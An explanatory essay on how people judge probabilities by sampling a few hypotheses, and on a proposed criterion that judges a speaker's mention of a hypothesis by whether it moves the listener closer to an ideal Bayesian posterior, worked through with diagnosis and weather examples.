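# Judging interventions on the hypotheses people consider against an ideal Bayesian posterior

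## How a few sampled hypotheses stand in for a full Bayesian posterior

People usually judge how likely something is from the explanations that occur to them. A doctor with a coughing patient thinks of a cold and perhaps of flu, and her confidence in the cold depends partly on whether she also thinks of tuberculosis. Someone can therefore change her judgment by mentioning a disease, without telling her anything new about the patient. This can help her or trick her. One way to tell which is to compare her judgment, before and after, with what a reasoner with unlimited time and memory would conclude from the same information. The comparison requires probability theory to work out what that reasoner would conclude, and psychology, which is much less settled, to explain how people with limited time reach their answers.

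### Bayes' rule

A hypothesis is a possible explanation or outcome, and the hypothesis space is the whole set of hypotheses over which a reasoner spreads probability. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence in question comes in. The likelihood is the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis once the evidence is in:

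P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) × P(h′)

Here h is the hypothesis and d the evidence, and the sum below the line runs over every hypothesis h′ in the space.

Suppose the coughing patient has exactly one of three diseases. Colds are twice as common as flu and four times as common as tuberculosis. The likelihoods come from an invented medical data set that Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman built for their simulations in *Where do hypotheses come from?* (2017).

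| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of a cough | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 57% | 0.50 | 0.286 | 71% |
| Flu | 29% | 0.05 | 0.014 | 4% |
| Tuberculosis | 14% | 0.70 | 0.100 | 25% |

The products add up to 0.4, and dividing each of them by 0.4 gives the posterior. The cough has raised the probability of tuberculosis from 14% to 25%. A doctor who never thinks of tuberculosis leaves its product out of the sum. She handles the other numbers correctly, but she divides by 0.3 instead of 0.4 and ends up 95% sure of a cold.

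### Counting samples instead of adding everything up

Real patients can have several diseases at once, which makes the sum grow quickly. Eight diseases, each present or absent, already make 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Twenty make over a million, and thirty over a billion. Other problems grow even faster. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) point out in *One and Done?* that just six variables allow more than three million patterns of cause and effect. The numerator of Bayes' rule still takes only one multiplication for the hypothesis at hand, but the denominator is hard to compute because it sums over every hypothesis.

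Statisticians get round this with Monte Carlo estimation. Instead of computing the sum, they draw N hypotheses at random, each with a chance equal to its posterior probability, and estimate a claim's probability as the share of draws in which it holds. The estimate is right on average for any N, but it is crude when N is small. A single draw can only give 0% or 100%. Three draws from the table above miss tuberculosis 42% of the time, while twenty miss it about 0.3% of the time.

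There is a catch, which is that drawing hypotheses with the right chances seems to require the very posterior that nobody can compute. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms that produce each sample by altering the last one, avoids the problem. Its best-known member, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, works like this in its simplest form:

1. Start at some hypothesis.
2. Propose another one, usually close to the current one (the same patient with one disease changed, say).
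3. Compare prior × likelihood for the two. If the proposal scores at least as high, move to it. If it scores lower, move with a probability equal to the proposal's score divided by the current one's, and otherwise stay put.
4. Record the current hypothesis, counting a stay as another visit, and go back to step 2.
5. After N visits, use the share of visits to each hypothesis as its estimated probability.

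Step 3 needs only the ratio of the two hypotheses' posterior probabilities. Both probabilities have the same denominator, a sum that is impossible to compute, and *The samplr package* (Castillo, Li and Sanborn, 2026) explains that it cancels in the ratio. In the example, a sampler at "cold" accepts a move to "tuberculosis" with probability 0.100/0.286, or 35%, and a sampler at "tuberculosis" always accepts a move to "cold". Over a long run, the sampler visits the hypotheses in proportion to their posterior probabilities.

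A few sampled hypotheses don't approximate the posterior well over a short run, and the estimate depends heavily on where the sampler starts. Suppose the sampler proposes one of the other two diseases at random each time, counts the start as the first visit and stops after five visits. The average estimate for tuberculosis is 45% if it starts at tuberculosis and 18% if it starts at a cold, while the posterior probability is 25%. After a hundred visits, the start makes little difference, and the two averages are 26% and just under 25%.

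Larger hypothesis spaces slow this down because proposals are local. In the simulations of Dasgupta and colleagues, the diseases formed a respiratory and a gastrointestinal group, and most proposals stayed within a group. A chain that began with one respiratory disease therefore overrated the other respiratory diseases at first. Statisticians commonly discard the early part of a chain for this reason, but a person who answers within ten seconds may have only that part.

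Dasgupta and colleagues assume that a person's chain starts at any hypothesis the question names. If the question names none, they assume it starts at a hypothesis drawn from the prior, which will tend to be a common one. This assumption is important because it is how a speaker's choice of words enters the calculation.

### Evidence that people judge by sampling

The idea that minds might run sampling algorithms is more than two decades old. The psychologists Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater are among its main advocates. *Probabilistic Biases Meet the Bayesian Brain* presents a bold version of the idea, in which the brain draws samples from memory or mental simulation and never calculates with probabilities.

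One reason to think people rely on a few sampled hypotheses is that their answers match Bayesian inference better as a group than individually. In 2006, Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked people to predict a cake's total baking time from how long it had already been in the oven, such as 45 minutes. The median answer came close to the median of the correct posterior. Individual answers varied widely, but Vul and colleagues stress that their distribution had the shape of the posterior, as if each person had drawn one or a few baking times from it and answered on that basis. They see the same pattern in an experiment where people learned to sort objects into two categories. Averaging over all possible sorting rules predicted the group's responses almost perfectly, but each person seemed to have picked one or a few rules and kept using them.

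Mozer, Pashler and Homaei objected in 2008 that a mind that uses only two samples is not Bayesian in any useful sense. They may be right about the word "Bayesian", but their objection doesn't refute the observation that a single person's answer can rest on very few samples.

If the samples form a chain, successive answers should resemble each other, and they do. Scatter alone wouldn't show a chain. In *Noise in Cognition*, Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025) review experiments in which people try, for example, to press a key every three seconds a thousand times. The errors are correlated over long stretches, and most changes between them are small, with a few very large ones. An algorithm that runs several chains and occasionally swaps them produces both patterns, while independent random error produces neither. Sanborn and colleagues concede that other mechanisms, such as switching between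 rules of thumb, could also make behaviour noisy, but argue that none of these yet accounts for the particular shape of the noise. Pressing a key at regular intervals is also a different task from weighing up explanations.

Dasgupta and colleagues came closer to ordinary judgment. They named one object in an imagined scene and asked how likely it was that the scene also contained an object from some group, sometimes listing a few members of the group. Their model fitted best with 230 samples when people had 20 seconds, 170 when they had five, and 110 when they had to remember digits at the same time. The number of samples fell under time pressure and memory load, as expected. But a second parameter also varied across the fits, and time pressure and memory load strengthened only some of the predicted biases. The figure of 230 also seems to conflict with "one or a few" samples. The reply is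 that the same hypothesis appears many times in a chain, so the number of distinct hypotheses is much smaller.

Hypotheses sampled for one question can also affect the answer to a later one. Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2017), in *Amortized Hypothesis Generation*, asked 84 people two related questions in a row. When the first question listed improbable objects (a cannon, a cow or a canoe near a table), people also gave lower answers to the second, which listed no objects. Listing probable objects first had no such lasting effect on average.

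*A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* (Rehder, 2025) probably reports the most telling recent test, because Rehder predicted a result nobody had seen. Suppose low interest rates cause both small trade deficits and high retirement savings. Someone who already knows that rates are low learns nothing more about deficits from hearing about savings, yet people regularly answer as if they did. Davis and Rehder had explained this error by short chains of sampled states that start where all the causal links are satisfied, with the variables all present or all absent. Rehder then taught people a network in which one cause has two effects and both of these influence a fourth variable. When all four links were promoting, the usual error appeared. When he described one link as inhibiting, no state satisfied all the links, so the chains had no natural starting point, and the error vanished as predicted.

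Spicer, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generated outcomes in risky choice reveal biased sampling and sequential dependencies*, had about fifty people in each of two experiments type possible outcomes of two gambles for two minutes before choosing one. People tended to choose the gamble whose typed outcomes were better on average, which supports the link between what comes to mind and what people decide. They also produced rare outcomes too often and avoided repeating themselves. The avoidance of repetition fits plain Metropolis–Hastings badly, because that algorithm repeats its current sample whenever it rejects a proposal, although what people type may not match what they think. Spicer and colleagues say that researchers agree little on which sampling process people use.

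A starting point does not always pull the answer towards itself. Castillo and colleagues describe experiments in which people first said whether a quantity was above or below a comparison value and then estimated it. A distant comparison value pulled the estimates towards it, but a nearby one pushed them away. A sampling chain can reproduce both results if the person stops sampling once the samples on one side of the comparison value sufficiently outnumber those on the other.

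People may leave out some hypotheses before they begin sampling. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) reports three experiments in which people's judgments were broadly consistent with Bayesian inference over a small set of relevant variables, put together for the specific problem. If people reason this way, more sampling won't help with a variable they left out at the start, because no chain can reach a hypothesis that involves it.

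### Rival accounts

The older alternative is retrieval from memory. In HyGene, published by Thomas and colleagues in 2008, people recall past cases similar to the evidence and draw hypotheses from them, but working memory limits how many they can hold. This explains why people overlook hypotheses and why listing examples can raise an estimate. Dasgupta and colleagues argue that it can't explain why listing improbable examples lowers an estimate, and that it has trouble with combinations a person has never encountered. They are defending their own model, but the two models do make different predictions about improbable examples.

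In Costello and Watts's noisy-counting model, people recall instances at the true rate p but misread each one with a small probability d, so their average judgment is d + (1 − 2d)p. With d = 0.1, a true 90% becomes 82% and a true 10% becomes 18%. The "Bayesian sampler" of Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) assumes that people count correctly but hedge because the sample is small, as if they had added β imaginary cases on each side. With N samples, the average judgment is (Np + β)/(N + 2β). Eight samples and β = 1 also give 82% and 18%, so average judgments of simple events can't distinguish the two models. Their predictions differ for conditional probabilities, where Zhu and colleagues found that their model fitted average judgments better. Which model best fitted the spread of individual answers depended on the sample size they assumed. Neither formula contains a starting point, so explaining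 how the things a question mentions affect judgments requires further assumptions.

A third family of models uses the mathematics of quantum theory. In these models, answering one question changes the state of mind that a person brings to the next. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) describes a study in which 1,451 Americans each gave 78 probability judgments about the 2020 election. A quantum model, which Pothos helped develop, consistently outperformed the Bayesian sampler in that study. The quantum model also assumes that people draw samples, so the result challenges the Bayesian sampler's probability theory more than its assumption of sampling.

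Metropolis–Hastings may well be wrong in detail. In both the retrieval and chain accounts, a judgment still depends on which hypotheses the person considers, but the accounts differ on which way a given prompt will shift the judgment.

### Ways of changing what a person considers

A sampling intervention changes which hypotheses or memories a person considers. The most direct kind is to name a hypothesis, as in "Could it be tuberculosis?" On the chain account, this sets the listener's starting point. A speaker can also ask "What else might it be?", which makes the listener keep proposing hypotheses of her own. Or the speaker can cue a memory, perhaps by mentioning a patient from last winter, so that some past cases come to mind more easily and weigh more in the count.

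Any of these can correct an omission, but can also overshoot. The doctor who had overlooked tuberculosis was 95% sure of a cold, while the posterior probability is 71%. If a colleague mentions tuberculosis and she then runs the five-visit chain starting from that hypothesis, her confidence in the cold drops to 51% on average.

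## The criterion and its possible formulations

On average, the colleague who mentioned tuberculosis left the doctor slightly closer to the posterior, about 20 points too low instead of 24 points too high.

The posterior criterion turns this comparison into a rule. A sampling intervention is legitimate when it moves a person's judgment closer to the benchmark posterior, the posterior that a reasoner with unlimited computation would hold. Write p₀ for the judgment without the intervention, p₁ for the judgment with it, q for the benchmark posterior and d for a measure of distance between probabilities. The intervention passes if

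d(p₁, q) < d(p₀, q)

The criterion combines the philosophical idea that manipulation moves people away from an ideal with a psychological account of how mentioning a hypothesis changes a judgment. No published work appears to combine them in exactly this form. The philosophers don't use sampling models, and the psychologists who build those models don't use them to judge speakers, so neither group is responsible for the combination's implications.

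### What the verdict depends on

We must specify the prior, the hypothesis space, the evidence, a model of the speaker and a baseline before we can apply the inequality. Bayes' rule uses the prior and the hypothesis space directly, so 71% would be the wrong target if colds were rarer in this doctor's town or if a fourth disease belonged on the list.

The benchmark posterior is conditioned on exactly the evidence the listener already has. An X-ray that nobody has shown the doctor does not affect her benchmark posterior, however informative it would be.

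The benchmark needs a model of the speaker because a remark can itself be evidence. Suppose the colleague has seen the X-ray and is twice as likely to mention tuberculosis if the patient has it. His remark then doubles the product for tuberculosis from 0.100 to 0.200, and the benchmark posterior for a cold falls from 71% to 57%. The doctor's average of 51% is then six points off. If the colleague instead sells tuberculosis tests and mentions the disease to every doctor he meets, his remark carries no information and the benchmark stays at 71%. The same q is used for both p₀ and p₁, so a speaker who brings information gets credit for it.

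The baseline is the hardest of the five to determine, because p₀ is what the person would have thought if the speaker had kept quiet, which nobody observes. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, discuss the same problem in measuring harm. The simplest baseline is the person's initial state, but people also change without being manipulated, often for the better. Some researchers therefore try to estimate how the person would have changed naturally. The choice of baseline can reverse a verdict. If the doctor would have thought of tuberculosis by herself within ten minutes and settled at 80%, the colleague's remark has left her 20 points off instead of nine.

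### Manipulation as movement away from an ideal

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares a manipulator to someone who adjusts another person's psychological levers, which are belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has ideal settings, and a person acts manipulatively when he tries to move one further from its ideal. Beliefs should be true, and Noggle adds that people should attend to a belief only if it is true and relevant to the situation. Iago's hints violate this ideal of attention when they lead Othello to take a misplaced handkerchief as evidence of adultery. On Noggle's account, someone who directs attention to relevant facts is offering counsel, even if he does it by non-rational means such as vivid description.

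This already covers sampling interventions, though not by name. Noggle doesn't provide a way to tell which facts are relevant, and he says that no decision procedure exists. The posterior criterion provides one for the special case of probability judgments. For example, tuberculosis is relevant to the coughing patient because leaving it out makes a cold look much too likely.

The two accounts differ on whose ideal counts. Noggle uses the influencer's view of what would be ideal for the other person. That keeps manipulation parallel to lying, since a liar asserts what he disbelieves. It also means that people can always tell whether they are manipulating, and Noggle thinks it makes little sense to forbid something people can't tell they are doing. A drawback is that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear does not manipulate anyone. Noggle accepts this and says we can condemn him on other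 grounds.

Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, extends the point with an imaginary egoist, Egon, who believes that the ideal state for other people is whichever one serves him. Egon lies, flatters and plays on emotions, but on Noggle's definition he never manipulates, because he never tries to move anyone away from what he considers their ideal. Under the posterior criterion, Egon's opinions make no difference, because q depends on the listener's evidence. The criterion has the drawback Noggle wanted to avoid, because a colleague who sincerely overestimates the probability of tuberculosis can fail it without knowing. It is therefore better suited to judging a remark or a practice than to blaming the person behind it.

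In her workshop draft *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill accepts the core of Noggle's account and changes two things. She treats "manipulate" as a success word, so someone who tries and fails has not manipulated anybody. She also adds a condition about self-interest, which she derives from pairs of cases. A father who makes his daughter feel excessive guilt so that she cancels a holiday manipulates her. An adviser tells a president that looking tough will get him re-elected, and the president becomes more self-interested than he ought to be. Like the daughter, the president has fallen short of an ideal, but Barnhill thinks the adviser has only given advice.

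Barnhill requires the manipulated person to fall short of an ideal in a way that is typically against that person's self-interest, or likely to be against it in the circumstances. She can't require that manipulation harm its target, because a nurse who flirts with a stubborn patient until he takes his heart medicine is manipulating him for his own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes the version she published in 2014, which keeps this condition but drops the draft's words "intentionally" and "the manipulator's".

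The posterior criterion shares Barnhill's focus on success but drops the condition about self-interest. A remark that moves a buyer's judgment away from the benchmark fails the criterion even if the mistake makes her money. The criterion is also much narrower than either definition because it applies only to probability judgments, and a flirting nurse or nagging teenager may not change any of these.

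### Idealizing information or idealizing computation

The closest published criterion is a pair of definitions in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney 2024). Tarsney wanted a standard for AI output that doesn't require deciding whether AI systems have intentions. Tarsney calls a statement deceptive if it tends to move people's beliefs further from those they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, and manipulative if it tends to move their choices further from those they would endorse under those conditions. Conditions are semi-ideal when a person has been shown all the publicly available information relevant to the question and has had enough time to deliberate.

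Tarsney also defines "further" for a yes-or-no question. If someone's probability is below the one she would reach under semi-ideal conditions, a statement misleads her if it lowers that probability, or raises it so much that she ends up further off on the other side. An overshoot that leaves her closer than before does not mislead her, as in the inequality above. To measure this, he suggests comparing people's beliefs before they see the statement (p₀), their beliefs afterwards (p₁), and the beliefs they endorse after a proper investigation (q). He thinks that making this comparison by hand for every AI system would take far too much work.

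Tarsney's standard gives people more information and more time without improving their reasoning, whereas the benchmark posterior assumes perfect reasoning from the information they already have. Suppose the doctor is given an archive of X-rays and misreads them for a week. Her conclusion can still set Tarsney's standard, but it can't set the benchmark posterior. If she hadn't seen the X-rays, the benchmark posterior would ignore them.

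Tarsney avoids full idealization partly because nobody can know what a person would believe under ideal conditions, and partly because he fears that it would justify paternalism. The first worry is serious. In the cough example, q is easy to calculate only because Dasgupta and colleagues invented the numbers. For most real questions, somebody has to choose a prior and estimate the likelihoods, whereas researchers can at least approximate Tarsney's standard by giving volunteers an afternoon in a library. But those volunteers may still overlook the same hypotheses as everybody else, and those are the hypotheses a sampling intervention works on.

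### Effects without intentions

Because the criterion depends only on effects, a selfish speaker can meet it. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026) gives an example. A leader estimates a follower's private characteristic from his behaviour, using a rule that on average recovers only about 46% of the true value. A follower with a tiny budget for manipulation distorts the estimate for his own benefit and happens to raise it to about 48%, which also improves the leader's results. With a larger budget, he makes her worse off than if he had not interfered.

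Some philosophers think an account based on effects misses what is wrong with manipulation. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, describes a politician who gives voters good arguments for protecting the environment but cares only about winning their votes. The voters respond reasonably to good reasons. Klenk still calls this manipulation, because the politician did not choose her arguments for their potential to reveal reasons. On his view, manipulation is a kind of negligence about whether one's influence shows people reasons. The politician would pass the posterior criterion if her arguments brought the voters' judgments closer to the benchmark.

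AI research uses both kinds of definition. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation by its process, as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) gives a definition that doesn't require intent, but concedes that this may be too broad because it covers jokes that briefly create a false belief and films with a plot twist.

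Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some now doubt that it has one. Barnhill argued in 2022 that for many practical purposes, it matters more to identify the particular feature that makes an influence look suspect. The posterior criterion is easiest to defend as a test for one such feature, whether a speaker has made someone's probability judgment worse. A speaker who passes may still be pushy or insincere.

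### Three ways of getting closer

The inequality at the start treats p₀ and p₁ as single numbers, but a judgment that rests on a few samples varies from person to person and from one occasion to the next. "Closer" can therefore mean at least three things:

- **Average:** the average judgment gets closer to q. In symbols, |E[p₁] − q| < |E[p₀] − q|, where E stands for the average over people or occasions.
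- **Squared error:** the expected squared error falls, so that E[(p₁ − q)²] < E[(p₀ − q)²].
- **Person by person:** nobody ends up further from q, and at least one person ends up closer.

The expected squared error equals the squared distance between the average judgment and q, plus the variance of the judgments. An intervention can therefore move the average closer to q and still increase the error, if it increases the variance by more than it reduces the squared distance.

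Before her colleague speaks, the doctor always puts 95% on a cold, and her squared error is 0.057. Afterwards her confidence in a cold can be anything from 0% to 80%, depending on how her five-visit chain runs. Her average confidence is closer to the posterior than before, but her expected squared error rises to 0.098, more than half of it from the scatter. If many doctors heard the same remark, 56% of them would end up closer to the posterior and 44% further away. The remark therefore passes on the average formulation but fails on the other two.

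Economists who study persuasion have encountered a more extreme version of the problem. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) explains that when a listener applies Bayes' rule correctly, the average of the posteriors a signal might produce always equals the prior. *Memory Manipulation* (2026) applies this to a decision-maker who starts at 50% and whose memory a manipulator has tilted towards signals that favour one answer. If she recalls no signals, her confidence in that answer drops below 50%, because she would have expected to recall some with a tilted memory. The manipulation therefore sometimes backfires, and its average effect is zero, but it raises the chance that she becomes very confident in the manipulator's answer. These averages are taken over all the evidence that might have turned up, whereas the doctor's average holds the evidence fixed. Both have the same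 weakness, which is that the average can stay the same while the distribution around it changes in the speaker's favour.

De Clippel and Zhang also analyse listeners who make mistakes with Bayes' rule, mainly mistakes in which the listener's posterior is a fixed function of the correct one. A sampled judgment does not fit this class, because when an uninformative speaker names tuberculosis, the doctor's answer changes even though the correct posterior stays the same.

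### A loophole in the squared error

Since the average formulation ignores scatter, the squared error looks like the obvious replacement. It has a problem of its own.

Suppose a company hires out marquees for garden parties. A marquee costs £500 and prevents £1,000 of damage if it rains, so a customer should hire one only if she thinks rain is more likely than not. The benchmark posterior for rain is 30%. Each customer recalls five similar days, each with an independent 30% chance of being wet, and answers with the share that were wet. The average answer is 30%, which is correct, so the expected squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 / 5 = 0.042 comes entirely from variation among customers' answers.

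Now suppose a salesman can replace everybody's answer with one fixed number. The error falls as long as that number is within √0.042, or about 0.205, of the benchmark. Anything from just above 9.5% to just below 50.5% will do, and he chooses 50.4%.

| Wet days recalled | Answer | Share of customers | Distance from 30% before | Distance at 50.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 16.8% | 30 points | 20.4 points |
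| 1 | 20% | 36.0% | 10 points | 20.4 points |
| 2 | 40% | 30.9% | 10 points | 20.4 points |
| 3 | 60% | 13.2% | 30 points | 20.4 points |
| 4 | 80% | 2.8% | 50 points | 20.4 points |
| 5 | 100% | 0.2% | 70 points | 20.4 points |

The expected squared error drops from 0.0420 to 0.0416, so he passes. But 67% of customers are now further from the benchmark, and the share who think rain is more likely than not has risen from 16% to 100%. A needless marquee costs £200 more on average than taking the risk, so the average loss per customer has risen from about £33 to £200.

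The salesman could do this just by supplying memories. If he reminded everyone of the same 125 days, 63 of them wet, and nobody thought of any others, they would all answer 50.4%. Going through 125 days would be impractical, but one wet day and one dry day would bring everyone to 50%, which also passes.

The fewer days his customers recall for themselves, the further he can raise their answers. If each of them recalled one day, he could raise everyone's answer to 75%, but if they recalled twenty, he would have to stop at about 40%. The limit also depends on how people turn samples into answers. If they add one imaginary wet day and one imaginary dry day to the five real ones, as in the Bayesian sampler of Zhu and colleagues, the limit drops to just under 46%, and he can no longer get anyone over one half.

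The choice of distance matters just as much. With the absolute distance instead of the squared one, the customers' expected error is 0.173, and the highest answer the salesman could persuade everybody of while still reducing that error is about 47%. Tarsney suggests the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a yes-or-no question, the divergence of a judgment p from the benchmark q is q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), which is infinite when p is 0 and q is not. Since 17% of the customers answer 0%, their expected divergence is infinite, and the salesman could improve on it by persuading everybody of almost any answer, even a 99% chance of rain.

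### Possible repairs

Requiring that nobody end up further from the benchmark would rule out what the salesman does, but it would also rule out nearly every other intervention. Suppose a speaker only gives each customer time to recall five more days. Nobody could object to that, and it halves the expected squared error to 0.021. But by chance, 13% of the customers would end up further from the 30% benchmark than they were after the first five days. The requirement is also impossible to check, because nobody can observe the same customer both with and without the extra time. An experimenter who compares two groups can estimate averages and squared errors, but not how the extra time changed each customer's answer.

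Another possible repair, based on Klenk's idea of negligence, is to apply the criterion to the salesman's policy over many days instead of to one conversation. His number, 50.4%, has nothing to do with the weather. On a day when the benchmark for rain is 10%, the customers' own five samples would give an expected squared error of 0.018, and his number would give 0.163. If the benchmark is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, the customers' expected squared error averages 0.033 without his help and 0.083 with it, so he fails. However, a cleverer salesman could look at the sky each morning and choose a number as high as the limit for that day allows. He would pass every time while always exaggerating the chance of rain.

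He is also constrained if expected squared error has to fall and the average judgment must not move further from the benchmark. He then can't shift customers' average if it is already right, but he has more room when they start out biased. Customers who forget about thunderstorms might average 10% when the benchmark is 30%. He could then take everyone to 49%, which is 19 points too high instead of 20 points too low. Anyone who should hire a marquee only at 40% or above would now hire one by mistake.

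That mistake shows that the squared error leaves out what people will use their judgments for. Suppose that customers' break-even points are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, because their parties differ in what rain would ruin. A wrong judgment p harms a customer only if her break-even point lies between p and q, and her loss grows with the distance of that point from q. Added up over all customers, these losses come to (p − q)²/2. The squared error is therefore a fair measure of harm when nobody knows what people will use their judgments for. But the salesman knows that all his customers break even at 50%, and he aims for judgments just above that.

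So when the decision is known, the criterion must also require that the decision's expected loss, calculated with the benchmark posterior, not rise. Tarsney's separate definition for choices supports a similar condition, since the 84% of customers who would not have hired a marquee now make a choice that, under better conditions, they would regard as worse. The expected-loss condition can't replace the others. A speaker who moved every customer's estimate of the chance of rain to 49.9% would sell no marquees and would lower the squared error, but every customer would still overestimate that chance by 20 points when deciding whether to cancel the band.

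The condition on the average, which rules this out, is sometimes too strict. Suppose an open-air cinema tells the true chance of rain only to people who overestimate it. Nobody ends up further from the benchmark, and the expected squared error falls from 0.042 to 0.019. But because the cinema doesn't correct underestimates, the average judgment drops from 30% to 21%. No individual customer seems to have grounds to complain of manipulation. A town council that polled the same people before deciding whether to move its summer fair indoors would have better grounds, because it would be relying on their average judgment.

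## A diagnosis question that names some of the diseases

The invented numbers for the coughing patient come from a larger network in which Dasgupta and colleagues ran their simulations. It has four respiratory and four gastrointestinal diseases, which a patient can have in any combination, and eight symptoms. Each disease can produce each symptom independently of the others, and every symptom also has a 1% chance of appearing for no reason:

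P(symptom | diseases) = 1 − 0.99 × Π(1 − w)

Here w is the chance that one disease produces the symptom by itself, and the product runs over the diseases the patient has. For example, someone with food poisoning and stomach flu has an 85% chance of nausea (1 − 0.99 × 0.3 × 0.5).

### Three wordings of one question

A patient has a fever, nausea and fatigue. How likely is it that a gastrointestinal disease caused them? This is a packed question, because it names only a category. An unpacked question also lists some members of the category. Dasgupta and colleagues ask two unpacked versions, one about "food poisoning, stomach flu, or any other gastrointestinal diseases" and the other about gastroenteritis, stomach cancer or any other gastrointestinal disease.

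All three wordings cover the same diseases, so probability theory requires the same answer to each. Adding up the 256 combinations of diseases puts it at about 91%. (If the doctor has also checked for the other five symptoms and found none, it is 86%.) The two lists differ a good deal in how well they fit the patient:

| Disease | Prior | w for fever | w for nausea | w for fatigue | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
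| Food poisoning | 20% | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 70% |
| Stomach flu | 15% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 32% |
| Gastroenteritis | 10% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 16% |
| Stomach cancer | 5% | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 6% |

The last column adds up to more than 91% because a patient can have several diseases at once. In real medicine stomach flu is a kind of gastroenteritis, but the network treats them as separate diseases.

In the simulations, naming the two likely diseases raises the judged probability of a gastrointestinal disease, and naming the two unlikely ones lowers it. Psychologists call the first effect subadditivity and the second superadditivity. Dasgupta and colleagues plot the differences between the wordings but not the judgments, so the plots don't show which wording comes closest to 91%. But a judgment can't exceed 91% by more than nine percentage points, so if a doctor would have said less than 82%, any reminder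 that raises her judgment must bring it closer to the benchmark.

### Why the judgment rises or falls

When a question names two diseases, the model splits its samples equally between two chains, one starting from each disease. For the packed question, it also runs two chains but draws their starting points from the prior.

A chain that starts at food poisoning stays there for a while because it rejects most proposals, which explain the symptoms less well. Each rejection counts as another visit to a gastrointestinal disease. A chain that starts at stomach cancer accepts nearly every proposal because nearly every other disease explains the symptoms better. Many of the proposed diseases are outside the gastrointestinal group, and the chain may settle on one of them. The list that includes stomach cancer therefore leads the model to draw more of its samples from outside the group.

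Both gaps shrink as the number of samples grows, in runs of up to a few thousand. A long chain reaches food poisoning even if the question doesn't name it, and if naming stomach cancer draws the chain away, it eventually comes back. Dougherty and Hunter found in 2003 that the rise is also smaller when people have more time to answer.

A similar explanation may fit a much older result. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel end in "-ing", and how many have "n" as their sixth letter. People gave higher numbers for "-ing", even though every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" also has "n" as its sixth letter. Zhu and colleagues suggest in *The Bayesian Sampler* that the ending gives people a better place to start sampling.

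### A chain worked by hand

Now take a patient who has exactly one of three equally common diseases. Given his symptoms, the posterior is 60% for food poisoning, 5% for stomach cancer and 35% for a cold, so the probability of a stomach disease is 65%. A listener starts at one of the three, proposes one of the other two at random, and answers according to where she is after that single step. What happens depends on where she starts:

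- **Food poisoning:** Half the time she proposes stomach cancer, and wherever that leads she is still at a stomach disease. Half the time she proposes a cold and accepts with probability 0.35/0.60, or 7/12. She therefore ends at a stomach disease with probability 1 − 7/24, which is 70.8%.
- **Stomach cancer:** Both alternatives are more probable, so she always moves. She ends at food poisoning half the time and at a cold half the time, which gives 50%.
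- **A cold:** She always accepts food poisoning, and accepts stomach cancer with probability 0.05/0.35, or 1/7. That gives 1/2 + 1/14, or 57.1%.

If nobody prompts a listener, she is equally likely to start at any of the three, and the average answer is 59.3%. These figures are averages over many listeners, each of whom answers 0% or 100%.

Naming food poisoning, the most likely disease, moves the average from 5.7 points too low to 5.8 points too high, so it is no more accurate than before. Naming stomach cancer leaves the average 15 points too low. Neither reminder passes the average version of the criterion.

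The squared error gives a different result for food poisoning. Naming it lowers the error from 0.245 to 0.210, while naming stomach cancer raises the error to 0.273. But the lower error is weak evidence that the reminder helps, because when people can only answer 0% or 100% and the benchmark is above one half, the error falls whenever more of them say 100%, and it would be lowest if they all did.

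If the listener takes more steps and answers with the share of them that ended at a stomach disease, the averages come together:

| | 1 step | 2 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 59.3% | 61.9% | 64.4% |
| A speaker names food poisoning | 70.8% | 68.4% | 65.7% |
| A speaker names stomach cancer | 50.0% | 57.0% | 63.4% |
| Benchmark | 65% | 65% | 65% |

After ten steps, both reminders still fail on the average formulation, but only by about a tenth of a point for food poisoning and one point for stomach cancer. These failures seem too small to matter much.

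These figures leave out the starting disease, which makes a big difference in such a small example. If the start counts as the first of two visits, the averages are 63% with no prompt, 85% after food poisoning and 75% after stomach cancer. Naming the unlikely disease now raises the judgment, because that disease makes up half the sample.

An unlikely example does lower the judgment when there are more alternatives. Suppose that seven other diseases share the cold's 35% equally, and that an unprompted listener starts at each disease as often as its probability warrants. Over five visits, including the start, she averages 65%. A listener who starts at stomach cancer averages 46%, because seven of the eight diseases she can move to are not stomach diseases. So the chain account predicts a lower judgment only if the example is improbable and there are many other diseases to move to.

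### Feeble alternatives and weak evidence

The same mechanism can make a hypothesis look stronger when a speaker lists unlikely alternatives to it. Windschitl and Chambers reported this "dud-alternative effect" in 2004. In the simulated version, the question is whether the patient has a respiratory disease rather than a gastrointestinal one. If the question describes the gastrointestinal side as gastroenteritis, stomach cancer or any other gastrointestinal disease, the chains start at the named diseases and soon leave them. A larger share of their visits then goes to respiratory diseases.

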